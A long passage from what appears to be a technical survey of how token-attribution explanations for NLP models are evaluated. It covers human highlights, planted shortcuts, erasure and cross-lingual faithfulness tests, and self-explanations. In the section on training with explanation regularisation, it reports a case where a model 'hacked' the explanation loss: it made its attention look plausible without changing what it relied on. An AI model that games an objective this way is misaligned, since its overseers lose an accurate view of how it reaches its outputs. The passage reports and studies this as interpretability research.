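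Talukdar and colleagues studied another demographic gap, between the groups that hateful posts target. For a BERT model explained with Integrated Gradients, mean AUPRC was highest on posts about women (0.58) and lowest on posts about refugees (0.47). The gap is 0.11, although the paper's summary reports 0.08. With SHAP, the score was highest on posts about Arabs (0.45) and lowest on posts about Jewish people (0.37). The best- and worst-scoring groups changed with the attribution method, so the gap can't come from the posts alone.

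The highlights could still contribute to it. Besides marking a larger share of the text for some groups, annotators might agree less about posts on others. If all three annotators of the 10-token text had marked tokens 3, 4 and 5, the attribution method's AP would have been 1 instead of the 0.50 it has against their actual majority highlight. A group whose posts contain more coded or indirect language could therefore have a low AUPRC even if the explanations were equally good. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may sometimes reflect ambiguous annotation, and that their estimates are less reliable for small groups such as refugees. Reporting α and the highlight share for each group would help separate these causes.

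They reduced the gap to 0.03 by training RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to predict the human highlights while hiding the target group from its internal representation. Hiding the group without training on the highlights reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.036, whereas training on the highlights alone barely changed it. Better overall agreement with annotators evidently doesn't guarantee equal agreement across groups.

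### Disagreement as noise or as information

One response to disagreement is to treat it as measurement error. On this view, each text has a best highlight, which annotators approximate with varying care, and the remedy is to screen workers, give precise instructions and take a majority vote over more people. Chiang and Lee's empty highlights are clearly errors. In LiveNLI, people's own explanations mention little more than half the words in the clauses they highlighted, so those highlights also look partly like noise.

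Others think datasets should record disagreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* argues that people of different backgrounds can reasonably differ over what makes a post hateful, and that a single majority view may silence those best able to recognize subtle forms of harm. It accepts that some variation is error. For sentence pairs, the case for recording disagreement doesn't depend on values, because a conclusion can follow for more than one reason. In *LITEX*, people who received the same reason marked very similar words, which supports this.

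Both kinds of disagreement are probably present in every dataset, but they need different corrections. Random errors lower every method's MAP and blur the differences between methods, so adding annotators helps. If there are two good reasons for a label, adding annotators only gives a better estimate of how popular each reason is. A model that relies on the less popular reason will have a low MAP even if its attributions are faithful and its reasoning is sound.

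For such texts, it would make sense to group annotators by their written reasons and check whether the attributions match any one group well. In the 10-token text, the method's AP of 0.87 against B's highlight might mean that the model's reasoning is similar to B's. Taking the best match biases the score upward, because with more highlights, a ranking is more likely to fit one by chance. The random baseline must therefore also take the best match over the same number of highlights.

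Evidence that graded highlights improve models is mixed. *Disagreeing Rationales* switched one type of model from majority labels and highlights to soft ones. AUPRC rose from 0.753 to 0.798 on HateXplain, where annotators disagree more, and fell from 0.831 to 0.814 on HateBRXplain. The training objective also changed, so the highlights may not have caused either result.

### Gold highlights that people did not write

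In the film review experiment, labelling with highlights took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Some researchers therefore generate the gold highlights automatically, but agreement with them can be almost meaningless if the generator resembles the method under test.

Zaman and Belinkov used an attribution method to build e-XNLI, a set of highlighted sentence pairs in 15 languages. They computed plain gradient scores with a multilingual BERT model and highlighted every English word that scored above 0.167, the threshold whose highlights agreed best with human highlights on e-SNLI. They then transferred the highlights to translations of the same sentences with a tool that matches words across languages.

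The plain gradient's MAP against these highlights was 1.0 in English. This was guaranteed because the highlights consist of the words it scores highest, so ranking words by those scores puts all the highlighted words first. Guided backpropagation with the L2 norm would also have a perfect score, because it computes the same gradient on BERT. Any other method loses points wherever it differs from the plain gradient, even where it is closer to what people would mark.

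In the other languages, MAP ranged from 0.543 for Chinese to 0.932 for Thai. These scores measure whether the method picks out corresponding words in two languages, not whether it agrees with people. The high Thai score is surprising because Thai was among the languages in which the models performed worst. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a few very long "words" might cover most of a sentence and raise the MAP expected by chance. Reporting the highlight share for each language would show whether this explains the score.

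Zaman and Belinkov had people check and correct the highlights for 30 sentence pairs in each of four languages. The F1 between the automatic and corrected highlights was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian. People who correct an existing highlight may leave doubtful words as they are, so independent highlights would probably agree less. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution in using the dataset because they checked only a small part of it.

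Mihaila also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024), to highlight thousands of training texts for two tasks, SST-2 (film review sentences) and CoLA (where the highlights mark what makes a sentence ungrammatical). Mihaila tested the prompts on a small set of texts with human highlights. For SST-2, the model's highlights had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, so the model marked about a third more tokens than people did (0.77/0.58 ≈ 1.33).

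For the test texts, two people reached an α of 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. The SST-2 value is far above the 0.3 that Sullivan and colleagues found for sentiment, though SST-2's single sentences are much shorter than full reviews. The paper's main text describes two people annotating independently, but its appendix describes two people verifying highlights that the language model had written. If they were verifying, a high α is unsurprising, because both started from the same suggestions and might have changed little. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that people would mark those words without suggestions.

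Mihaila used the highlights to train ExpNet, a small network that predicts human highlights from BERT's attention weights. To test it on one task, Mihaila trained it on the other two, including HateXplain. This prevents ExpNet from learning the words typical of the test task, but it may still learn Claude's tendencies, such as marking more words than people do. If the test highlights began as Claude's suggestions, ExpNet could have an advantage over attribution methods that were not trained on Claude's highlights. Scoring all methods on a few hundred texts that people highlighted without seeing any suggestions would show whether it does.

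## Experiments in which the words a model relies on are known

Mean average precision (MAP) against human highlights depends on both the model and the attribution method. Even if every annotator marked the same words, a low score could mean that the model relied on other words, or that the attribution method misidentified those it relied on. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they already know which words the model relies on. Several groups have produced models for which this is known, mostly by planting a cue in the training data.

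### Four cases behind one score

Two hypothetical models both classify the earlier film review, "The plot drags but the acting is superb", as positive. The highlighted words are "acting is superb". One model relies only on "superb". The other relies only on "but", because it has learned that reviews containing that word tend to be positive. An attribution method may be faithful or unfaithful to either model. The table assumes that a faithful method gives the top rank to the word the model used and orders the other seven words at random.

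| The model relies on | Attribution method | Expected average precision (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | faithful | 0.72 |
| "superb" | unfaithful: random scores | 0.53 |
| "but" | faithful | 0.42 |
| "but" | unfaithful: looks up emotive adjectives in a list | 0.72 |

An accurate explanation of the sensible model and a fake explanation of the shortcut model have the same MAP. The accurate explanation of the shortcut model has the lowest MAP, below random ordering. Anyone who chose an attribution method for the shortcut model by MAP would pick the word list, which hides the shortcut.

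A real model probably uses sensible words in some texts and shortcuts in others. With the values in the table, the faithful method would score below the word list if the model used the shortcut in any texts, and below random ordering if it used the shortcut in more than about 63% of them.

MAP is easier to interpret when we already trust the attribution method, because a low score is then evidence about the model. Knowing which words the model relies on also helps, because we can then test the method.

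### Objections to agreement, and replies

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness, and they also object specifically to gold labels. They argue that an attribution method should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, but gold labels introduce people's beliefs about what the model ought to do. Their example is a system trained on human-written explanations to produce its own. Its explanations will sound plausible, but nothing in its training makes them describe the model.

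They would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful than demand perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails.

One reply is that agreement is useful for judging the model. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, uses agreement this way. It tests the explanation method on faithfulness and two other properties, but uses agreement with human highlights, measured by AUPRC, to test whether the model is right for the right reasons. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a case where this would help. A model that detects arguments may overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics, and comparing it with human reasons can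 expose this.

This reply holds only if the attributions are faithful. If they are not, we would wrongly conclude from the word list in the table that the shortcut model is right for the right reasons. Rathee and colleagues themselves object to calling agreement "accuracy", because an explanation can resemble human reasoning without reflecting the model's.

Mihaila defends agreement for the sake of people who read explanations, calling it a more principled measure for high-stakes uses than erasure tests of faithfulness. Erasure tests delete words, which produces unnatural text, and a model may compensate for the missing words. These are real weaknesses, but they don't make agreement a measure of faithfulness.

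Agreement with human annotations is a more natural goal when nobody needs to know how the model works. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mention text annotation, where plausible highlights may save people time, and contrast it with debugging, where a developer needs to find the words the model used.

### Planting a shortcut

For the debugging case, Bastings and colleagues trained models to follow rules that they had chosen themselves. They used three datasets: SST-2, with short film review sentences; IMDB, with reviews about ten times longer; and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The rules use special tokens that never occur in the original texts:

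- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Each synthetic example was a real text with the special tokens inserted at random positions and its label replaced with the one the rule required, so a glowing review could have a negative label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also had a single special token inserted but kept their original labels, so that the model would have a reason to use both tokens.

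They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict those labels. On ordinary test texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models had learned the shortcut alongside the original task.

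For the two-token rules, these checks don't quite establish that a model uses both tokens. A model that used "#0" and ignored the context token would also have perfect accuracy on a test set where the two always appear together. The lone tokens in the training data should discourage this, but testing on texts with only one of the tokens would have shown whether the model relied on both. If a model did use only one token, a faithful method's score would drop because it ranked the other one low.

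Bastings and colleagues scored the attribution methods by precision at k, with k equal to the number of shortcut tokens, and by mean rank, the average depth in the ranking needed to find all of them. Mean rank shows failures that AP partly hides. If the two shortcut tokens are at ranks 1 and 26, AP is 0.54. If they are at ranks 2 and 3, AP is 0.58. Precision at 2 is 0.50 in both cases, but a developer would have to read 26 words to find both tokens in the first case and three in the second.

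### Rankings that depend on the model

The table shows precision on SST-2 for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. A random ranking would have a precision below 0.10.

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Plain gradient, signed mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
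| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The L2 version of the plain gradient is almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input does poorly on BERT and well on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

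How well an attribution method performs also depends on the type of shortcut. For the LSTM, gradient times input always ranks a single planted token first, but its precision on IMDB falls to 0.35 for the token in context. For the LSTM on SST-2, Integrated Gradients is best for the token in context and gradient times input is best for the ordered pair.

These results and Atanasova and colleagues' benchmark of agreement with people both favour unsigned gradients for BERT, but they conflict for the LSTM. On the benchmark's tweets, the LSTM's plain gradient had a higher MAP than LIME or gradient times input with the mean. In the planted tests with two tokens, it does much worse than both. The datasets differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests, as the benchmark's untrained-model control already did, that the LSTM's gradients agree with people for reasons other than faithfulness.

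A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For BERT and the ordered pair on SST-2, Integrated Gradients has a precision of 0.71 with mask tokens as its baseline input and 0.14 with padding tokens. Bastings and colleagues also describe a study that, citing the 2020 benchmark, averaged signed gradients and found a single planted token only 12–13% of the time. They attribute this failure to the averaging. Their own results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

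### What a known cause adds to the score

Precision at k and AP are calculated the same way whether annotators or experimenters supply the gold tokens. With a verified shortcut, a faithful method should score close to 1, so a low score is evidence against the method. Nobody knows what a faithful method should score against human highlights, and it might be 0.9 for one model and 0.4 for another. A verified shortcut also avoids the problem of annotators disagreeing about the gold tokens or stopping too early. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, similarly says that such experiments supply a ground truth for what the model relies on, which human highlights alone cannot do.

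All of this depends on the model actually using the planted cue. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that several models can fit the same data equally well while using different inputs, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Knowing how the data were generated is therefore not enough to know which inputs a model uses, so *XAI-Units* pairs its synthetic datasets with handcrafted models whose workings are known exactly. However, a method that explains a handcrafted model well may still fail on a trained one.

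*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier tests on tabular data, many of which define the important inputs without examining the model. To address this problem for images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. In ordinary photographs, a bird may always appear against the sky, so a model could recognize the sky instead of the bird. Because the *Waldo* backgrounds are unrelated to the shapes, it is reasonable to assume that the model uses the shapes, though this is still an assumption.

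Rathee and colleagues reason that if adding links between items changes a model's prediction, the model must have used those links. They choose items with incorrect labels, link them to training items with the same label, and retrain the model. They then score the explanations only for the chosen items that the retrained model predicts correctly.

### Milder shortcuts

A token such as "#0" that always determines the label is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used shortcuts closer to the accidental patterns in real data. They inserted actors' names into IMDB reviews so that one name occurred with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. A shortcut appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

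Swapping the actor's name had a large effect but did not change every prediction. The model classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original actor's name, and 54% with the name it associated with negative reviews. For negative reviews, the opposite swap lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When shortcuts appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model relied on them almost completely.

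When the shortcut is mild, it is less clear how a faithful method should rank the words. About two thirds of the positive reviews that the model classified correctly may have stayed correct after the swap. The name was not decisive in those reviews, so a faithful method might rightly rank other words above it. Scoring only the reviews whose prediction changes would give a clearer test, but would leave out those where the name had a subtler effect.

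Eshuijs and colleagues compared each name's score across two versions of the same review, one with the shortcut name and one with a random name, rather than ranking the words within a review. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated shortcut names from random ones. A method that gives high scores to all names could have an AP of 1 for finding the planted name, but its AUROC in this comparison would be only 0.5.

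LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients did, and so did a new method that traces the influence of individual attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens). The new method also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores than LIME did, and needed one pass through the model instead of 3,000. However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same shortcuts, so it may work less well on other kinds of shortcuts.

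### Training a model to match the highlights

If a model relies on the wrong words, an obvious remedy is to train it to use the words that people highlighted. Explanation regularisation does this by adding a second term to the training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is large when the model's attributions differ from the human highlights, and λ sets its weight. Ferreira and colleagues asked whether training with this loss changes what the model relies on, or only the attributions that appear in the loss. They trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2 and scored it with several attribution methods, including some not used in training.

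One version used attention weights from the model's top layer in the explanation loss. Another used attention rollout and constrained the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value it could reach. The table shows AP against the human highlights. As outside checks, it includes ALTI and DecompX, which both track each token's contribution through the whole model.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
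|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.398 | 0.507 | 0.612 | 0.583 |
| With top-layer attention | 0.767 | 0.505 | 0.641 | 0.580 |
| With attention rollout, loss forced low | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.849 | 0.770 |

Training with top-layer attention nearly doubled AP for attention, from 0.285 to 0.531 on 50 Yelp reviews, but barely changed it for the other methods. AP for DecompX, for example, fell from 0.395 to 0.380. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had "hacked" the explanation loss. By the top layer, the position of "superb" can already contain information from "but" and every other word, so the model can attend to the highlighted positions in that layer and still base its answer on whatever it used before.

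Rollout covers every layer and is harder to satisfy in this way. Forcing its loss to stay low raised AP for all the methods in the table, which suggests a real change in what the model relied on. But the model's F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST-2, and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews, which it had not trained on. Training with top-layer attention, which seemed to change what the model relied on very little, raised the Yelp score slightly, to 95.1.

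Ferreira and colleagues found no clear correlation between their models' agreement with human highlights and their accuracy on new kinds of review. This complicates Sarti and colleagues' observation that poor agreement usually accompanies a failure to generalize, but Ferreira and colleagues tested only one architecture on one task, so the relationship may hold elsewhere. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models to direct attention to human highlights. BERT improved on arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the benefit was inconsistent across tasks and models.

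Agreement with human highlights is weaker evidence that a model relies on the highlighted words when the model has been trained to increase that agreement. If, without such training, 60% of models that rely on those words and 20% of models that don't have a MAP above 0.70, then a score above 0.70 triples the odds that a model relies on them. If training on highlights raises MAP above 0.70 for 95% of the models in each group, the same score leaves the odds unchanged. Scoring the model with a different attribution method recovers some of the lost evidence, but only if that method is faithful and the training did not affect it directly. ALTI, for instance, is partly based on attention weights, which may be why its agreement with the highlights rose slightly when the training used top-layer attention.

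An attribution method trained on human highlights can agree with them better without describing the model more faithfully. Mihaila trained ExpNet this way and left BERT unchanged. On HateXplain, ExpNet had a token F1 of 0.473 against the human highlights, compared with 0.396 for the best other method. BERT's predictions and its reasons for them stayed the same, so the higher score can't mean that the model improved. ExpNet might still describe BERT more faithfully than the other methods, but its training rewards only agreement with highlights. Planting a shortcut such as "#0" in BERT would be a good test, since no annotator would mark it as a reason for calling a post hateful.

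### Controlling which text a language model uses

With larger language models, researchers can control the source of an answer without retraining. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradict what they learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model relying on memory completes "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in" with "Newport". If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so "Ankara" becomes the gold token.

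The experiments tested five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in four situations: one passage that contradicts the model's memory, one irrelevant passage with a distracting answer, two contradicting passages, and one contradicting passage with one irrelevant passage. The metric was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the gold token's rank, which equals MAP when each text has one gold token.

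With one contradicting passage, the median score across models and datasets was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for Integrated Gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. MechLight is a new method that displays the attention of the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival. A method could score about 0.345 by ranking the answer third in every text, or by ranking it first in a third of the texts and hundredth in the rest. The chance level falls with passage length, from 0.18 at 20 tokens to 0.05 at 100, so occlusion's score may be close to chance on the shortest passages.

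Integrated Gradients came second on this measure but did poorly on another, in which Sun and colleagues checked whether an explanation gives the passage more weight when the model used it than when the model answered from memory. For Integrated Gradients, the difference was usually near zero. The method often finds the answer word in the passage, but its scores are little help in telling whether the model took the answer from there. A test limited to texts where the model used the passage would not have shown this.

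MechLight was the best method overall, but it was helped by having the rival answer, which it compares with the model's answer to choose its attention head. Outside a controlled experiment, a user often wouldn't know the rival answer.

When there were two long passages, every method had a positional bias. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients scored the later passage higher, while the attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher, and swapping the passages did not remove these biases. Since the methods were explaining the same models, these opposite biases can't all be faithful, although the models may give more weight to text in some positions.

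Sun and colleagues also read 200 cases in which the model copied the answer from the passage but none of the top five tokens matched it. On short texts, the top tokens were often punctuation or words such as "the". On longer ones, they were often names next to the answer. Some were question words such as "who" or "in what country". Counting question words as errors may be too strict, because the model uses the question to select the fact. The gold token here is certainly a cause of the answer, but not the only one.

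### Simple cues and natural reasons

Planted cues are simpler than most reasons a model or a person would have for choosing a label. Bastings and colleagues chose rules about individual words because a heat map can display those. They doubt that anyone could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. A planted "#0" also doesn't test whether a method can handle relations between phrases, such as the contradiction between "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The experiments with contradicting passages have the same limit, because each answer comes from one source. Sun and colleagues leave questions that require combining evidence from several passages to future work.

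A model's prediction can also depend on the absence of a word. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of texts that differed by a known edit to their sentiment, and scored internal features of GPT-2 instead of tokens. The attributions recovered inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but for deletions the AUROC was 0.520, hardly better than chance. The problem is more basic for token attributions, because a deleted word does not appear in the ranking.

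Failing a planted test is more informative than passing one. If a method can't find a single special token that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler causes in the same model. A method that scores perfectly with one token can still fail with two, as gradient times input did on the LSTM.

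## Comparisons with faithfulness tests, other agreement measures and users

Planting a shortcut reveals which words a model relies on, but it requires training a model specially for the test. For a model already in use, researchers delete words, translate the text or ask people what they understood from an explanation. If mean average precision (MAP) correlated with the results of these tests, it could be an easier substitute for them. The evidence is mixed, and much of the apparent agreement between MAP and the tests comes from how the attribution methods treat the signs of their scores.

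### Deleting words to test faithfulness

Erasure tests remove words from a text and record how the model's output changes. The two most common come from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the predicted label when we remove the top-scored words. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those words.

Suppose a model gives the film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution method's top three words are "superb", "but" and "acting". If removing those words lowers the probability to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Neither test uses human highlights, and a faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

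Researchers usually repeat the test with different numbers of words. Zaman and Belinkov average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Atanasova and colleagues mask 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points and compute the area under the performance curve. A small area means performance fell early, so the method had found words the model needed.

Deletion tests give sensible results when each word's true contribution to the prediction is known. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used logistic regression, where these contributions can be read directly from the model. On film reviews, deleting words in their known order of importance changed the prediction after 4.5% of the words on average. The figure was 4.7% for LIME's order when LIME used 5,000 altered texts, 17.5% when it used 500, and 66% for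 random order.

Neural networks are harder to test this way because they respond to combinations of words. Without its top three words, the film review reads "The plot drags the is", which is unlike anything in the training data. The probability might fall because the missing words mattered, or because the model behaves erratically on broken sentences. Atanasova and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still made high-confidence predictions with most of the input removed.

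*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, which is to remove the words and retrain the model. Retraining makes the broken sentences familiar to the model, but the test is then run on a new model, which may have learned to use other words.

### Do faithful methods agree more with people?

Atanasova and colleagues warn that models with high faithfulness scores do not necessarily agree well with people, and vice versa. On e-SNLI, for example, the plain gradient has nearly the same masking area for BERT (38.0) and the LSTM (38.3), but its MAP is higher for BERT (0.614) than for the LSTM (0.502).

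However, comparing areas between classifiers is risky because a weak classifier's performance curve starts lower. On film reviews, the LSTM has the smallest area for every method, but it is also by far the least accurate classifier there. Comparing methods on one classifier is safer, as in this table for BERT on e-SNLI. The last column shows the error in predicting the model's confidence from the attributions.

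| Attribution method | MAP | Masking area (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.258 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.259 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.224 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.158 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.242 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 53.4 | 0.242 |
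| Random ranking | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.276 |

In this study, methods with higher MAP also tend to be more faithful, as measured by the masking test, where a smaller area is better. The correlation between MAP and masking area is −0.80 across all nine versions of the methods. It is negative for every combination of classifier and dataset, ranging from −0.14 to −0.87.

Most of this correlation comes from the difference between methods with unsigned scores and those with signed scores. The four unsigned versions, three of which are almost the same method, do well on both measures. Among the five signed versions for BERT on e-SNLI, the correlation is only −0.06. A researcher using MAP would have chosen the unsigned gradients, which are also best on the masking test, but MAP would not have helped in choosing among the rest. The published area and standard deviation for Shapley sampling are also identical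 to those for the random ranking, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The two measures can conflict. For the CNN on tweets, guided backpropagation with the mean has a MAP of 0.50, below the 0.57 of random ranking. Yet its masking area is 44.9, better than the 64.7 of Shapley sampling, which has a MAP of 0.79. A MAP below chance therefore doesn't always mean that a method has failed to find words the model needs. The Shapley sampling result also raises doubts about the masking test, since it is odd that a method that works by removing words does worse than random ranking, which has a listed area of 56.5.

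A user might also want an explanation to convey how confident the model is. Atanasova and colleagues used the differences between the attribution scores for each label to predict the model's confidence. The table shows the error after they balanced the training texts across confidence levels. LIME halves the error of random scores, whereas the gradient methods with the highest MAP barely reduce it. Atanasova and colleagues expected the perturbation methods to do well because they measure changes in confidence directly. Someone who chose a method by MAP alone would learn almost nothing from its attributions about the model's confidence.

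### Using translations instead of deletions

Zaman and Belinkov designed a faithfulness test that avoids broken sentences. It uses Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, so matching words should have similar attribution scores.

The test computes attribution scores for an English text and its translation, and a separate tool matches words between the two. If "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr" in German, the test adds the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compares the sum with the score of "8pm". The result is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over texts and over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

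| Attribution method | Cross-lingual correlation | Comprehensiveness | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.651 |
| Layer activation, L2 | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.437 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.633 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.653 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.522 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.547 |
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.407 |

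Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the most plausible and the most faithful methods are different. This holds for the top row by only a small margin, since gradient times input with the L2 norm is the most faithful method on the cross-lingual test and its MAP is only 0.002 below the best. That gap is smaller than the variation in the 2020 benchmark, where the MAP of these methods on e-SNLI varied by 0.003 to 0.004 between training runs of BERT. That benchmark also gave gradient times input both the highest MAP and the smallest masking area for BERT on e-SNLI. The plain gradient is the most faithful method in the table by comprehensiveness, and it also has the highest MAP.

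The comparison also mixes models and datasets. The cross-lingual scores come from multilingual models on translated sentence pairs, and the MAP scores come from an English BERT on e-SNLI. Even a large difference in the rankings could be due to the change of model.

Layer activation is a better example of a conflict. It ranks second on the cross-lingual test but has a much lower MAP than the gradient methods with the L2 norm. Across all 13 versions of the methods, the correlation between cross-lingual faithfulness and MAP is 0.43. Without the two versions of layer activation, the correlation is 0.95, although much of that again reflects the gap between signed and unsigned scores.

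I don't consider layer activation's result strong evidence of faithfulness, because the test measures consistency. A multilingual model may represent a word and its translation similarly, and the signals would then be similar in size whether or not the model uses them for its prediction. A bilingual list of emotive adjectives would do even better on the test without using the model. Consistent explanations therefore don't show that a method is faithful, although inconsistent ones can count against it.

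Attributions that are inconsistent across languages can still be faithful. The average correlation was 0.41 for Spanish and 0.14 for Thai, and across seven languages it rose with the model's accuracy. A model that handles Thai poorly may rely on different words in Thai, and a faithful method should show this.

Zaman and Belinkov prefer their test partly because it separates the methods more clearly. Its standard deviation across methods was 0.25, compared with 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They attribute the small differences in the erasure tests to noise from unnatural inputs. But a wide spread doesn't make a test valid. Comprehensiveness also has a correlation of 0.78 with MAP across the 13 versions, which would be surprising if comprehensiveness were mostly noise. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the correlation is only −0.32.

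### Agreement measures that disagree with one another

MAP and the overlap measures are all meant to capture plausibility, so they should rank explanations similarly. *Disagreeing Rationales* tested this on two hate speech datasets, using attention weights as attribution scores and AUPRC as the ranking measure.

| Pair of measures | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| IoU-F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
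| Token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IoU-F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| AUPRC and soft comprehensiveness | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Soft comprehensiveness is an erasure test that weakens each token in proportion to its score instead of deleting it. Its correlations with AUPRC are slightly negative, so attributions that agreed more with human annotations did not tend to be more faithful here.

IoU-F1 and AUPRC are almost uncorrelated because IoU-F1 depends on a cut-off for selecting tokens and, in ERASER's version, on an overlap threshold of 0.5. The paper's appendix gives a different formula, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is algebraically identical to token F1. But one model has an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and a token F1 of 0.504, so the study presumably used the threshold.

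Average precision (AP) depends on the order in which a model ranks the tokens, while IoU-F1 depends on whether the cut-off falls in about the right place, so the two can disagree. For example, a model might rank all four highlighted tokens in a 20-token text first, but with only the top token passing the cut-off. Its AP is 1, but its IoU is 0.25, which is too low to count as a match. Another model might rank three wrong tokens first and the highlighted ones at 4 to 7, with all seven passing the cut-off. Its IoU of 0.57 counts as a match, but its AP is only 0.43.

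Real models in the study show the same pattern. One scored 0.141 on IoU-F1 and 0.745 on AUPRC. A version trained on every token that any annotator had marked scored 0.495 on IoU-F1 and 0.239 on AUPRC. A paper that reported only one of these measures could make either model look much better than the other, depending on which measure it reported.

The correlation is very uncertain because it rests on ten configurations, each trained with one random seed. A 95% confidence interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.62 to 0.64, and leaving out the two models above raises the correlation to 0.37. Training also differs between configurations, so the result may not apply to comparisons of attribution methods on a single model. It does show that the measures can disagree, which is a good reason to report both.

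### Explanations that language models give themselves

Another way to get an explanation is to ask a language model which words led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* did this with four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models classified film review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about the climate.

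A self-explanation is a set of words without a ranking, so AP would depend heavily on how the software handled ties. The study used Cohen's κ instead:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which the model and the people agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If a model selected "superb", "but" and "acting" in the film review and the annotator marked "acting is superb", they would agree on six of eight words. Chance agreement is 0.53, so κ is 0.47. Token F1 would be 0.67, but F1 is not corrected for chance and tends to be higher when people mark about half the text. The correction in κ has the same form as the one in chance-corrected MAP.

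κ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film review sentences. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for forced labour, depending on the model and the type of abuse, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims. The human annotators' agreement with one another on the climate claims was only 0.36, so the values there are not as poor as they look.

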